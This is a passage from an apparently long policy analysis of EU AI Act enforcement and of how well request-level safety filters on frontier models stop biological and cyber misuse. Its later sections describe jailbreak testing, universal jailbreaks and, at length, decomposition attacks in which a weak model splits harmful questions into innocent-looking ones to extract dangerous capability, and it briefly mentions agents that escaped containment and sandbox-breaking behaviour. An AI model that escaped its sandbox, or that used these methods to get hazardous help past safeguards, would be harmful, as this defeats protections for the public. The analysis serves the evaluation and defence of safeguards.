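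A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, and the Commission can appoint its members as evaluators without an open call. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who might know of weaknesses in a filter that the company hasn't reported.

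The Commission's test facilities seem to be unfinished. In September it said it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. It did not say which model versions it would test. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with safety evaluations, including one contract for AI agents. There is no public sign that it has completed an Article 92 evaluation. The spokesperson's statement in December that it had "only sent requests for information" suggests that it had not begun one on either company's models in connection with the incidents.

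Before August the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). By June Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That month Anthropic also cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The EU's July cybersecurity plan still relied on negotiated access to American models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

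When a company gives ENISA access to a model such as Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the agency can find out what the model could do to European networks and help defenders prepare. This access is not a compliance check. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and it works on terms agreed with the company. If the company relaxes its filters for the agency's work, ENISA will learn little about the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter.

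Article 92 lets the Commission compel access to a model, so it no longer has to wait for a company to offer it, but it is less certain to get that access in practice. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released. A company could face both a European demand for access and an American instruction to refuse. The Commission could fine the company or keep the model off the EU market, but it would not learn how well the filters work by doing either.

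Both measures would also be politically risky. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and in July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he said the EU was "robbing" them. SaferAI, a non-profit, has still called on the Commission to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The six months end on 2 February 2027.

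In November three organisations, including Pour Demain, argued in a letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. For example, if a company measures a miss rate on its own test set, the Office can't tell from the number alone how hard the test was.

### The public record on request-level filtering

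Officials' most relevant remarks have been about monitoring. In July one Commission official said that the incidents showed the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers". In Lisbon Virkkunen called monitoring a model after release an obligation under the Act. These remarks imply that a provider can't just install a filter at launch and leave it alone. But neither speaker said whether it would be enough to monitor each exchange separately or whether a provider would have to look for patterns across an account.

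Virkkunen went further in an October interview, saying that a company that describes its own system as very dangerous should not put it on the market. Taken literally, that is stricter than the Code, whose test is the risk that remains after safeguards. There is no sign that the Office has adopted her remark as policy.

The Office has not stated publicly what miss rate it would accept for a given risk, or whether providers must include capability assembly in their risk scenarios. It also hasn't said whether a company that relies mainly on request-level filtering needs other safeguards. It may have raised these matters in its private dialogues, where companies discuss confidential details of their security. The lack of a public statement therefore doesn't show whether the Office has approved a provider's safeguards or found fault with them.

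Formal proceedings over the escaped agents might not settle whether filtering each request is adequate either, because the Commission could decide such a case entirely on how the companies contained their agents, assessed the risk and reported what happened. The Commission would be more likely to address filters through the August replies on monitoring after release, or by testing a model itself with and without safeguards.

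## How well do filters catch the harmful requests they are built to catch?

How often a filter fails depends a good deal on who writes the test. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals on severe biology requests, 0.2% of the responses were unsafe. In a test with requests chosen by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, Astra had its safeguards switched on and failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. Both tests measured Astra against a policy on what a model should refuse, and every filter also starts from such a policy.

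### From a written policy to a threshold

In the policy, the company describes what to block and which similar requests to allow. A rule against helping people make a nerve agent needs accompanying rules that allow questions about how pesticides work or how hospitals treat poisoning. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. In the company's first study of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues gave these rules to a language model, which wrote examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, and then trained the classifiers on those examples. If the company changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain without waiting for real cases of misuse.

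The company then sets the threshold at which the trained classifier will block. OpenAI uses two tiers. Fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a slower, specially trained model identifies which threat category, if any, the answer belongs to and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. A false alarm in the first tier uses only a little computing time, but a miss is more serious because the second tier never examines the exchange.

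For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks Astra's answer while the model is still writing it. Like the linear probe in Anthropic's system, the classifiers for this task use numbers that the model computes as it writes. If they predict harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user, who may notice only a pause, while a separate check either confirms the problem or lets the answer continue.

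### Error rates when misuse is rare

Even a tiny false-block rate (the share of harmless requests that a filter stops) can affect many people, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones.

Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with a 1% miss rate and a 0.1% false-block rate stops 99 of the 100 but also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests. Only about one blocked request in 1,000 is harmful, so a single block is weak evidence about the person who triggered it.

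The company can move the threshold in either direction. The figures below are invented, but the trade-off is typical:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Harmful requests stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | 0.01% | 90 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.1% | 99 | 100,000 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 1% | 99.9 on average | 1,000,000 |

Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one adds 10,000 false blocks for each additional harmful request stopped, and moving from the middle to the strict one adds a million. Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on what the missed request could lead to. A million false blocks may be justified to prevent a step towards a mass-casualty weapon, but few people would accept that many to stop one more phishing email. A company therefore has good reason to set different thresholds for different subjects.

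Anthropic reduces the harm of false blocks by passing some flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so a student whose question trips the filter can still get an answer. According to its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious. They sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so that figure can't be compared directly with a rate per request.

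The example simplifies two things. Nobody knows how many harmful requests a company receives, since it can count only those it detects. The miss rate also isn't fixed, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. One of OpenAI's tests allows for this by using an automated attacker that adapts to the model's answers over several turns. Astra passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

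In practice, filter failures also tend to be correlated. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different prohibited requests, so for someone who has one, the 1% chance of getting through no longer applies separately to each request. The most informative tests therefore measure both how many requests get through and how hard it is to find such a method.

### Anthropic's studies, 2025 and 2026

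For the 2025 study, testers spent thousands of hours attacking classifiers that guarded against questions about weapons of mass destruction. Sharma and colleagues then tried a random sample of the testers' prompts on several versions of the system. With no safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Training it to refuse reduced the share only to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

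The last figure, 0.5%, understates the miss rate. Most of the prompts failed even on a model with no safeguards, perhaps because an elaborate attempt to disguise a question can also spoil the answer. Of the attacks that would have worked on that model, roughly 3% still worked against both classifiers. That is a strong result, and the comparison makes a good case for separate classifiers over trained refusal alone, at least for the models of that time.

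The drawback was the number of false blocks. An improved version blocked fewer harmless requests than the one the testers had attacked, but its false-block rate on real traffic was still about 1.74%, or 1.74 million harmless requests a day in the example above. Nobody had attacked the improved version directly, and the researchers cautioned that its apparent robustness might not be representative.

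The 2026 successor flagged 0.05% of live exchanges, which would be about 50,000 a day at 100 million exchanges a day. In that study, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, from the old pair of separate classifiers to the final two-stage system. They measured how many serious weaknesses testers found per thousand attempts and how many hours it took on average to find one. They counted only attempts by testers whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, so that idle use would not make the results look better.

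The final design was the most robust of the four and needed the least compute. The classifier had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the trade-off in the table isn't permanent. But Anthropic was testing its own system in both studies. It graded answers to prohibited questions, and nobody tried to use those answers to complete a harmful project.

### How long an expert needs

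The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of testing. AISI measures robustness mainly by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to comply with most harmful requests.

The time needed to bypass safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. A 40-fold increase from ten minutes, for example, would be nearly seven hours, which is a large improvement but still less than one working day.

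The progress was also far from universal. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also attributes the gains to targeted investment, for instance in separate classifiers, and says that a more capable model isn't automatically better protected. It also warns that robustness varies a lot by subject, provider and type of access. The 40-fold figure comes from a narrow category in which companies had invested heavily, so it would be wrong to assume similar progress elsewhere.

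The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak is probably a better measure of whether a filter is robust "under adversarial pressure", as the Code of Practice requires, than its miss rate on a fixed list of questions. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The attackers in the chemistry scenario had several months, so a safeguard that holds for several hours might not stop them. But AISI's testers are professionals, and a few people with some university chemistry might take much longer to find a jailbreak, or give up.

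AISI's figure also doesn't measure how quickly a company fixes bypasses. The first person to find a bypass has to put in all the hours, but anyone they share it with can use it with almost no effort. A company therefore needs to notice and fix bypasses quickly as well as make them hard to find.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models

AISI's measurements date from before the current models. OpenAI published several results for Astra alongside those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

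| What the test measured | Who chose the requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | OpenAI | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | OpenAI | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | OpenAI | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | SecureBio | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | SecureBio | 99% | 95.3% |
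| Known types of jailbreak resisted, severe biology | OpenAI | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Known types of jailbreak resisted, cybersecurity | OpenAI | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI's tests in the table ran the model without the classifiers used in production, so the complete system should do better. The jailbreak scores exaggerate the progress because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, which partly explains Sol's low scores. OpenAI had a separate attacker, not used in training, write half of the prompts to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training material.

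In both sets of biology results, greater caution came with more refusals of harmless requests. In OpenAI's test, Astra's unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio also found more refusals of harmful requests and nearly five times as many refusals of harmless ones. Part of Astra's improvement in biology may therefore come from a stricter threshold for refusing requests.

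Some of the gap between OpenAI's 0.2% and SecureBio's 17.1% may reflect a disagreement about policy, which a better classifier wouldn't resolve. SecureBio decided for itself which requests should be refused, and it may have included some that OpenAI's policy allows. When it assessed Sol, it also noted that the answers that get through vary in how dangerous they are. The gap still matters to regulators, because a provider can lower its measured miss rate by defining fewer requests as harmful.

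Later in September, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treats as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. Sol alone resisted 85.8% of jailbreak attempts seeking high-risk biological help, and Luna alone resisted 73.8%, compared with 97.3% for Astra. Results for a company's flagship therefore don't necessarily apply to its other models.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards as a whole. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the system had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches had even more inside information, including the model's written reasoning, and they found new ways to get help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). The company says it has put fixes in place and that some universal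 jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 both report that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For both models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity, accepting that more harmless requests would be blocked while it worked on the classifiers.

A clean result in testing before release does not mean that no serious weakness remains. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, a post on a personal blog, reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty for Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. By 1 July it had added a new classifier to block a bypass that had prompted US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security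 Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The two reports are compatible, since the bypass need not have been universal.

The new classifier stops that bypass "in over 99% of cases", a good repair made within about three weeks of launch. But that figure covers only one known technique, so a regulator can't use it to predict how well the filter will stop the next one.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says the safeguards are equally robust. If so, it has removed many false blocks without weakening the safeguards. But blocks would also fall if the filter missed more harmful requests, so the AI Office would need to see the miss rates for both versions before accepting that claim.

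All these figures come from two companies that have invested heavily in filters. AISI found that robustness varies widely, so the figures are a poor guide to how well Google's or xAI's filters work.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Harmful requests are easier to filter in biology than in cybersecurity, mainly because fewer people have an everyday reason to ask the biology questions that worry the companies. Someone who wants to make a toxin more stable is either a specialist or a cause for concern. In cybersecurity, looking for a flaw to fix involves much the same work as looking for one to exploit, and many programmers do some of that work.

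The companies' policies reflect this. Help Net Security reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and hand them to the less capable Opus 5. This rule is very broad, but it affects fairly few people, and their organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. In cybersecurity, the classifiers block narrower activities, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. In Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

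Astra's scores also suggest that cybersecurity is harder than biology. The model resisted 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks and 98.2% of those seeking severe biological help. This isn't conclusive, because the prompts differed and the older Sol model had done much better on the cyber set than on the biology one. Opus 5.5 is a clearer example of the difficulty. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious ones least often.

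A false-block rate can leave out many of the blocks that honest users face. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", so if a policy prohibits penetration testing, blocking an honest professional tester doesn't count as an error. OpenAI checked whether its safeguards obstruct defensive work by asking Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the looser ones that OpenAI offers to verified defenders. Under OpenAI's policy, most of the failures with the standard safeguards were probably correct blocks.

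Cybersecurity is easier to test in one respect, because a program either breaks into the test system or it doesn't. Researchers can therefore measure completed harmful tasks in a closed environment. OpenAI does this with ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require working exploits. The company first checks whether a jailbreak gets the model to do prohibited work, then measures how much of its skill the model keeps, since an attacker gains little from a model that complies but writes broken code. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on Astra by this measure.

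Anthropic made a comparable measurement of Fable 5 and reported that, with its cyber classifiers on, the model scored about the same on cybersecurity tests as Opus 4.8, the weaker fallback model that answers in its place. For someone who asks directly, the filter therefore removed nearly all of the advantage that the new model would have given. This comparison comes much closer to measuring uplift than a count of refusals does. It also shows that the safeguard's effectiveness is limited by how safe the fallback model is.

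Researchers cannot ethically run the equivalent test in biology, because it would mean making a dangerous pathogen. They have to grade written answers instead and infer from them what a person could achieve. Filters score better in biology, but this extra inference makes it harder to estimate how much harm they prevent there.

### The case for filters

OpenAI bases its safeguards on the hypothesis that someone seeking serious help with a biological weapon would have to come back repeatedly for advice tailored to whatever had just gone wrong. It is therefore less worried about a single response getting past one layer of safeguards, and aims to make getting help difficult enough that the whole project becomes impractical.

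If a person needs ten prohibited answers and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, they will need about 1,000 attempts on average, about 990 of which will be blocked. A novice is likely to give up long before that. A universal jailbreak would undo most of this protection, but finding one takes skill and time, and AISI's results show that a determined company can make it take much more of both.

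Several imperfect filters can also catch far more than one. If 2% of harmful requests get past the model's trained refusal and a classifier misses 5% of those, only one in 1,000 gets through. This holds only if the two don't fail on the same requests. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. The fall from 14% to 2% to 0.5% in Anthropic's 2025 study is evidence that extra layers can help in practice.

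Separate classifiers are also quicker to fix than the model they protect. Anthropic was able to respond to the June bypass by adding a classifier to Fable 5. Otherwise, it might have had to retrain the model or keep it off the market. Using separate classifiers also lets a company start with a strict threshold and relax it as the classifiers improve, roughly as Anthropic has done with Fable since June.

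Blocks also help investigators find accounts that may be misusing the model. A single block is weak evidence of misuse when 999 out of 1,000 are false alarms, but an account that repeatedly triggers the filter on the same dangerous subject is worth investigating. OpenAI puts accounts that pass certain risk thresholds through deeper automated review and sometimes human review. It can then apply stricter filters to an account, limit its access or close it. Some of those accounts will belong to toxicologists and security researchers doing their jobs, so the reviewer needs more evidence than the number of blocks.

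Without filters, a company with a model like Astra or Fable would have to either give everyone the model's full capabilities or withhold the model from most people. That is a strong argument for filters, and the published tests suggest that good ones stop most direct attempts to get prohibited help. However, filters slow misuse and give the company leads on it only when someone asks for something the policy prohibits. Someone who can get what they need from permitted answers would not be slowed down and would leave no record of blocked requests.

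## Can a harmful capability be assembled from requests that each pass?

In tests, requests that each passed have together provided at least part of a harmful capability. When researchers asked GPT-5 a set of dangerous biology questions directly, it answered about 1% correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. A much weaker model that asked GPT-5 for related, more innocent-looking information could answer about half. It is less clear how much this would help a real person, since some harmful tasks are hard to split into smaller requests and many of the pieces are available elsewhere.

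### What a single request leaves out

Some harmful tasks consist of parts that harmless users also ask for. A request for one of these parts doesn't show what the person will do with the answer, so a filter that examines only that request can't distinguish misuse from harmless use, even with a more accurate classifier.

Suppose someone asks for a program that copies every file in a folder to another computer. A small business needs one for its backups, and a thief could use the same program to steal documents. Both might type the same sentence, in which case a filter that allows it may help the thief, while blocking it leaves the business without backups.

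A jailbreak may disguise a prohibited question, but the question is still somewhere in the text, so a company can train its classifier to recognise more disguises. Such training doesn't help with the copying program, because there is nothing further in the text to recognise.

Human experts have the same difficulty. Three cybersecurity experts helped to select the requests for *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which sorts them into benign, high-risk and ambiguous. The ambiguous ones ask for help that has both good and bad uses, or leave out who authorised the work or what the target is. The final set contains 50 of each kind by design, so it doesn't show how common ambiguous requests are. The researchers kept a request only if all three experts agreed on its category, and for the 50 ambiguous requests the experts agreed that either limited help or a refusal could be reasonable.

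A filter must still allow or refuse each request. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that safety systems sometimes make arbitrary choices, refusing some legitimate requests and allowing some harmful ones. To remedy this, he proposes a form of vetted access.

### A task in three parts

A simple calculation shows what it would cost to stop capability assembly by blocking requests anyway. Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, and 10,000 harmless users ask for each of them. The filter can't distinguish the attacker's three requests from the other 30,000, so it blocks a random share *b* of them all. Each of the attacker's requests gets through with probability 1 − *b*, and the attacker needs all three. The chance that the filter stops a single attempt is therefore:

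1 − (1 − *b*)³

| Share of such requests blocked | Single attempts stopped | Harmless requests denied, out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 300 |
| 5% | 14% | 1,500 |
| 20.6% | 50% | about 6,200 |
| 50% | 88% | 15,000 |

To stop half of all attempts, the company has to refuse about 21% of harmless requests. This holds only if the attacker gives up after one refusal. If the attacker repeats each blocked request once and the filter judges the repeat independently, the same policy stops only about 12% of attempts.

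These denials would barely change a company's published false-block rate. At 100 million requests a day, 6,200 extra blocks would add about 0.006 percentage points. The blocks would fall on a small group of users, perhaps everyone who works in one technical field, and a regulator who looked only at the overall rate would miss the effect on that group.

Random blocking stops more harmless requests than necessary, however. Because the attacker needs every part, the company can concentrate on the part that harmless users request least. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that if the attacker gets one attempt and nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless ones, the attacker's lowest achievable success rate for a single task is 1 − *B*/*D*. Here *D* is the number of harmless requests for the least-requested part, and *B* is the number of harmless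 requests that the company is prepared to block on average. In the example, stopping half of attempts means blocking 5,000 harmless requests, compared with 6,200 under random blocking, and stopping all of them means blocking 10,000.

The benefit is modest when all three parts are equally popular. But if only 100 harmless users ask for one of them, the company can stop every attempt by blocking that part, with only 100 false blocks. A task with one unusual part is therefore much easier to block than a task made entirely of common ones, provided the company knows which part is unusual. This may partly explain why a broad filter is more practical in biology than in cybersecurity.

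### Measuring what a set of answers gives away

Most safety tests check whether any single answer is prohibited. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring what a person has learned from all the answers together. Its "inferential adversary" succeeds by becoming more confident of the right answer to a prohibited question, even if the model's policy allowed every output.

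Their measure compares the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange, *p*, with the confidence afterwards, *q*:

leakage = *q* × log(*q*/*p*)

A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but only the first gives someone an answer worth acting on. Multiplying by *q* makes the first leak 100 times as large as the second.

A company could try to guarantee that no set of answers leaks more than a fixed amount of information. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers don't depend on one another in certain ways, *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε in total. Otherwise the total can be higher. To keep the guarantee while allowing more questions, the company has to reduce how much each answer can leak.

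One way to enforce such a limit is to return the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks one unit, and the company wants 50 questions to leak no more than one unit in total. Each response may then leak only 0.02 units on average, so the model can answer just 2% of the time, even when harmless users ask the same questions.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees such a limit must cause some loss of this kind. The loss depends on how much of what harmless users want to know overlaps with the prohibited knowledge, so people who ask about unrelated subjects need not lose much. The guarantee would be hard to use in a real product, because the company would have to know what attackers already believe and list every question whose answer it wants to protect.

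Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem to data privacy. Removing names from a medical dataset doesn't make it anonymous if a combination of age, postcode and diagnosis fits only one person. Privacy researchers responded by limiting what all the released data reveal together, and Glukhov and colleagues want AI companies to make the same change.

They also ran an experiment with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. On average, a small model gained more information from a larger one through questions on related topics than through an automated jailbreak, and it triggered the filters less often. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that accepts them can together complete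 harmful tasks far more often than either can alone.

Later work showed a weakness in the WMDP experiment. Two Claude models from 2024 and 2025 answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so a user could have gotten those answers from them by asking directly.

### A benchmark of questions that models refuse

That finding comes from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, first circulated as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They wanted questions that a provider would refuse, because otherwise a test can't show that anyone got past a safeguard. The questions also had to be too hard for a weak model to answer by itself, or the test couldn't show uplift.

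Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous and more difficult ones. They kept the 4,042 biology questions on which several capable models agreed about the answer, since they had no other check that it was correct. Discarding questions that safety-trained Claude models were willing to answer left 1,227. Discarding those that two weaker open-weight models could usually get right left 50, about 1% of the original candidates. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

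In the main experiment, the attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that could make up to 12 requests to a stronger model before choosing an answer to each question. With GPT-5's help, it got 50.6% of the biology questions right, compared with 18.7% for the best of four conventional jailbreaks on GPT-5. The two approaches did about equally well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused fewer of the direct questions. Assembling answers therefore had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that was best at refusing.

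The rise from 1% to 51% overstates how much GPT-5 contributed. Its refusals counted as wrong answers, even though random guessing among the four options would be right a quarter of the time. When Qwen answered the smaller questions itself, it scored about 30%, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 percentage points.

GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions, so its safety training appears to have caught many of them, but the attacker still made progress with the answers it gave. This is an imperfect demonstration of the argument from ambiguity, which concerns requests that look entirely ordinary, but it may be closer to what happens in practice.

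The gains in cybersecurity were smaller because the models refused far fewer of those questions when asked directly, so an indirect approach had less to add. There were only 15 questions, so each one changes the result by nearly seven percentage points, which makes it weak evidence about cybersecurity in general.

Brown and colleagues also tested defences by measuring how often a detector gives a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the smaller questions. After the researchers trained it on examples of each, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the smaller questions. The smaller questions therefore contained some clues, though fewer than a jailbreak does. The harmless requests in this test also came from splitting up exam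 questions, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

Judging each user's most suspicious requests together worked better. It raised a larger classifier's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms remained a serious problem. When at most a tenth of a harmful user's requests were harmful, and the researchers set the system to catch 90% of such users, more than 80% of its alarms were wrong. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), most monitors that could read a whole interaction caught 78% to 96% of split tasks within a fixed limit on false alarms. However, no monitor can catch a split task this way if it can't connect the requests.

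### Tests on newer models

Three studies from 2026 examined newer models or more realistic tasks. The broadest, *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), started from 600 harmful aims in a range of subjects. A model without refusal training turned each aim into five neutral questions, eight other models answered them separately, and the first model combined the answers. The eight models answered about 90% of the questions without any sign of refusal. GPT-5.2 refused outright 1.8% of the time and in part 19% of the time, but a partial refusal can still contain useful information.

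GPT-5.2 answered far more of the 2025 benchmark's questions than GPT-5 did. This doesn't mean that the newer model is less careful, because Brown and colleagues chose unusually dangerous questions.

Liao and colleagues also asked whether more capable models make the problem worse. When four AI judges compared the combined answers in pairs, larger models in the Qwen and Gemma families could give more help than smaller ones. A theorem in the paper suggests why. The risk from a real model's combined answers differs by at most √(*k*Δ/2) from the risk from an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in its training data. Here *k* is the number of questions and Δ measures how far the real model falls short of the ideal one. As models improve, Δ shrinks and the real risk approaches the ideal model's risk. The theorem implies that if the ingredients of a harmful plan are scattered through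 the training data, a better model will tend to reproduce them more faithfully. It doesn't imply that every larger model is more dangerous, because the ideal model's risk may be low.

The evidence that people could use these combined answers is weak. The judges only said which of two results was more helpful, some pairs of judges often disagreed, and no human expert checked their judgments. The researchers also had no data on how often people try this in practice.

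*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* measures success more strictly, because each task is a program that either passes a set of tests or fails. The researchers wrote about 500 harmful programming tasks and ran them only in a closed environment. The main group consisted of 491 tasks that two commercial models refused and that the attacker's own model could not complete alone. For 262 of these (53%), a protected model supplied every part in response to separate requests, and the assembled program worked. For the other 229, some part or the assembled program failed.

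The attacker had only one plan for each task and could not retry, so a persistent person might do better than 53%. But each task came with a list of two to six required components, which made it unusually easy to divide. The study shows that models can supply all the parts of a working harmful program, but 53% is not an estimate of how many real cyberattacks people could assemble this way.

The main contrary evidence comes from AISI. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Each test used 12 successive requests to cover a crime from planning to expansion. Police and policy experts helped check the scenarios. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of responses, while 5.6% of responses contained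 material a criminal could use immediately, or something more advanced.

Models gave more help when the requests had an innocent explanation, such as research for a security talk, than when they stated a criminal purpose. This comparison measures the effect of the stated purpose, because both versions were split into the same 12 steps, although Mai and colleagues describe the difference as an effect of splitting up the task. The result directly supports the argument from ambiguity, since the information requested was identical and the models had only the user's word for its use.

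The low scores are reassuring about fraud, at least by people who make little effort to get around safeguards. They are less informative about whether someone could assemble a harmful capability from separate requests. The requests were fixed in advance, so they couldn't be adapted to the model's answers, and the grader scored each response separately instead of testing what someone could do with all 12. Fraud may also be a poor guide to other risks, since a scammer's main difficulty is often winning a victim's trust rather than finding information.

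None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's "safety context" system might catch some of these attempts, and Anthropic's broad biology filter would probably block many parts that earlier models supplied. Even so, given these results, a provider would struggle to argue that capability assembly is unforeseeable and that it can leave it out of its risk scenarios.

### Where the argument is weakest

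The argument assumes that a harmful task can be divided into parts that are each permissible. Some tasks include a step that is recognisably dangerous however it is described, and a good filter can stop them there. A provider can also change its policy to prohibit a necessary part, but this blocks more harmless users the more widely that part is needed. Capability assembly therefore limits how much protection a provider can get from a filter that rarely inconveniences anyone, though request-level filtering is still useful.

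Another assumption is that the attacker knows what to ask. The experiments make this look easier than it probably is. In the 2025 benchmark, Qwen had four multiple-choice options, one of them correct, when it generated questions for GPT-5, while someone planning an attack has no such list. The programming tasks already specified their components. Liao and colleagues gave their model only the aim, which is more realistic, but they didn't test whether the resulting plans worked.

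Combining the answers also takes skill. A person has to notice when answers conflict, when one is wrong and when something is missing. For software, a computer can do much of this by running the program and reporting errors. A biology project would also need laboratory work, which none of these experiments included, so only trials with people can show how often a novice with the right answers would still fail.

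The gain also depends on what the attacker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with stronger open-weight models as the attacker. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with help, so for anyone who could run that model, GPT-5 added nothing measurable on these questions. Llama 3.1-405B rose from 34% to 71%, but its low starting score was partly due to refusals, which someone with a copy of the model could remove.

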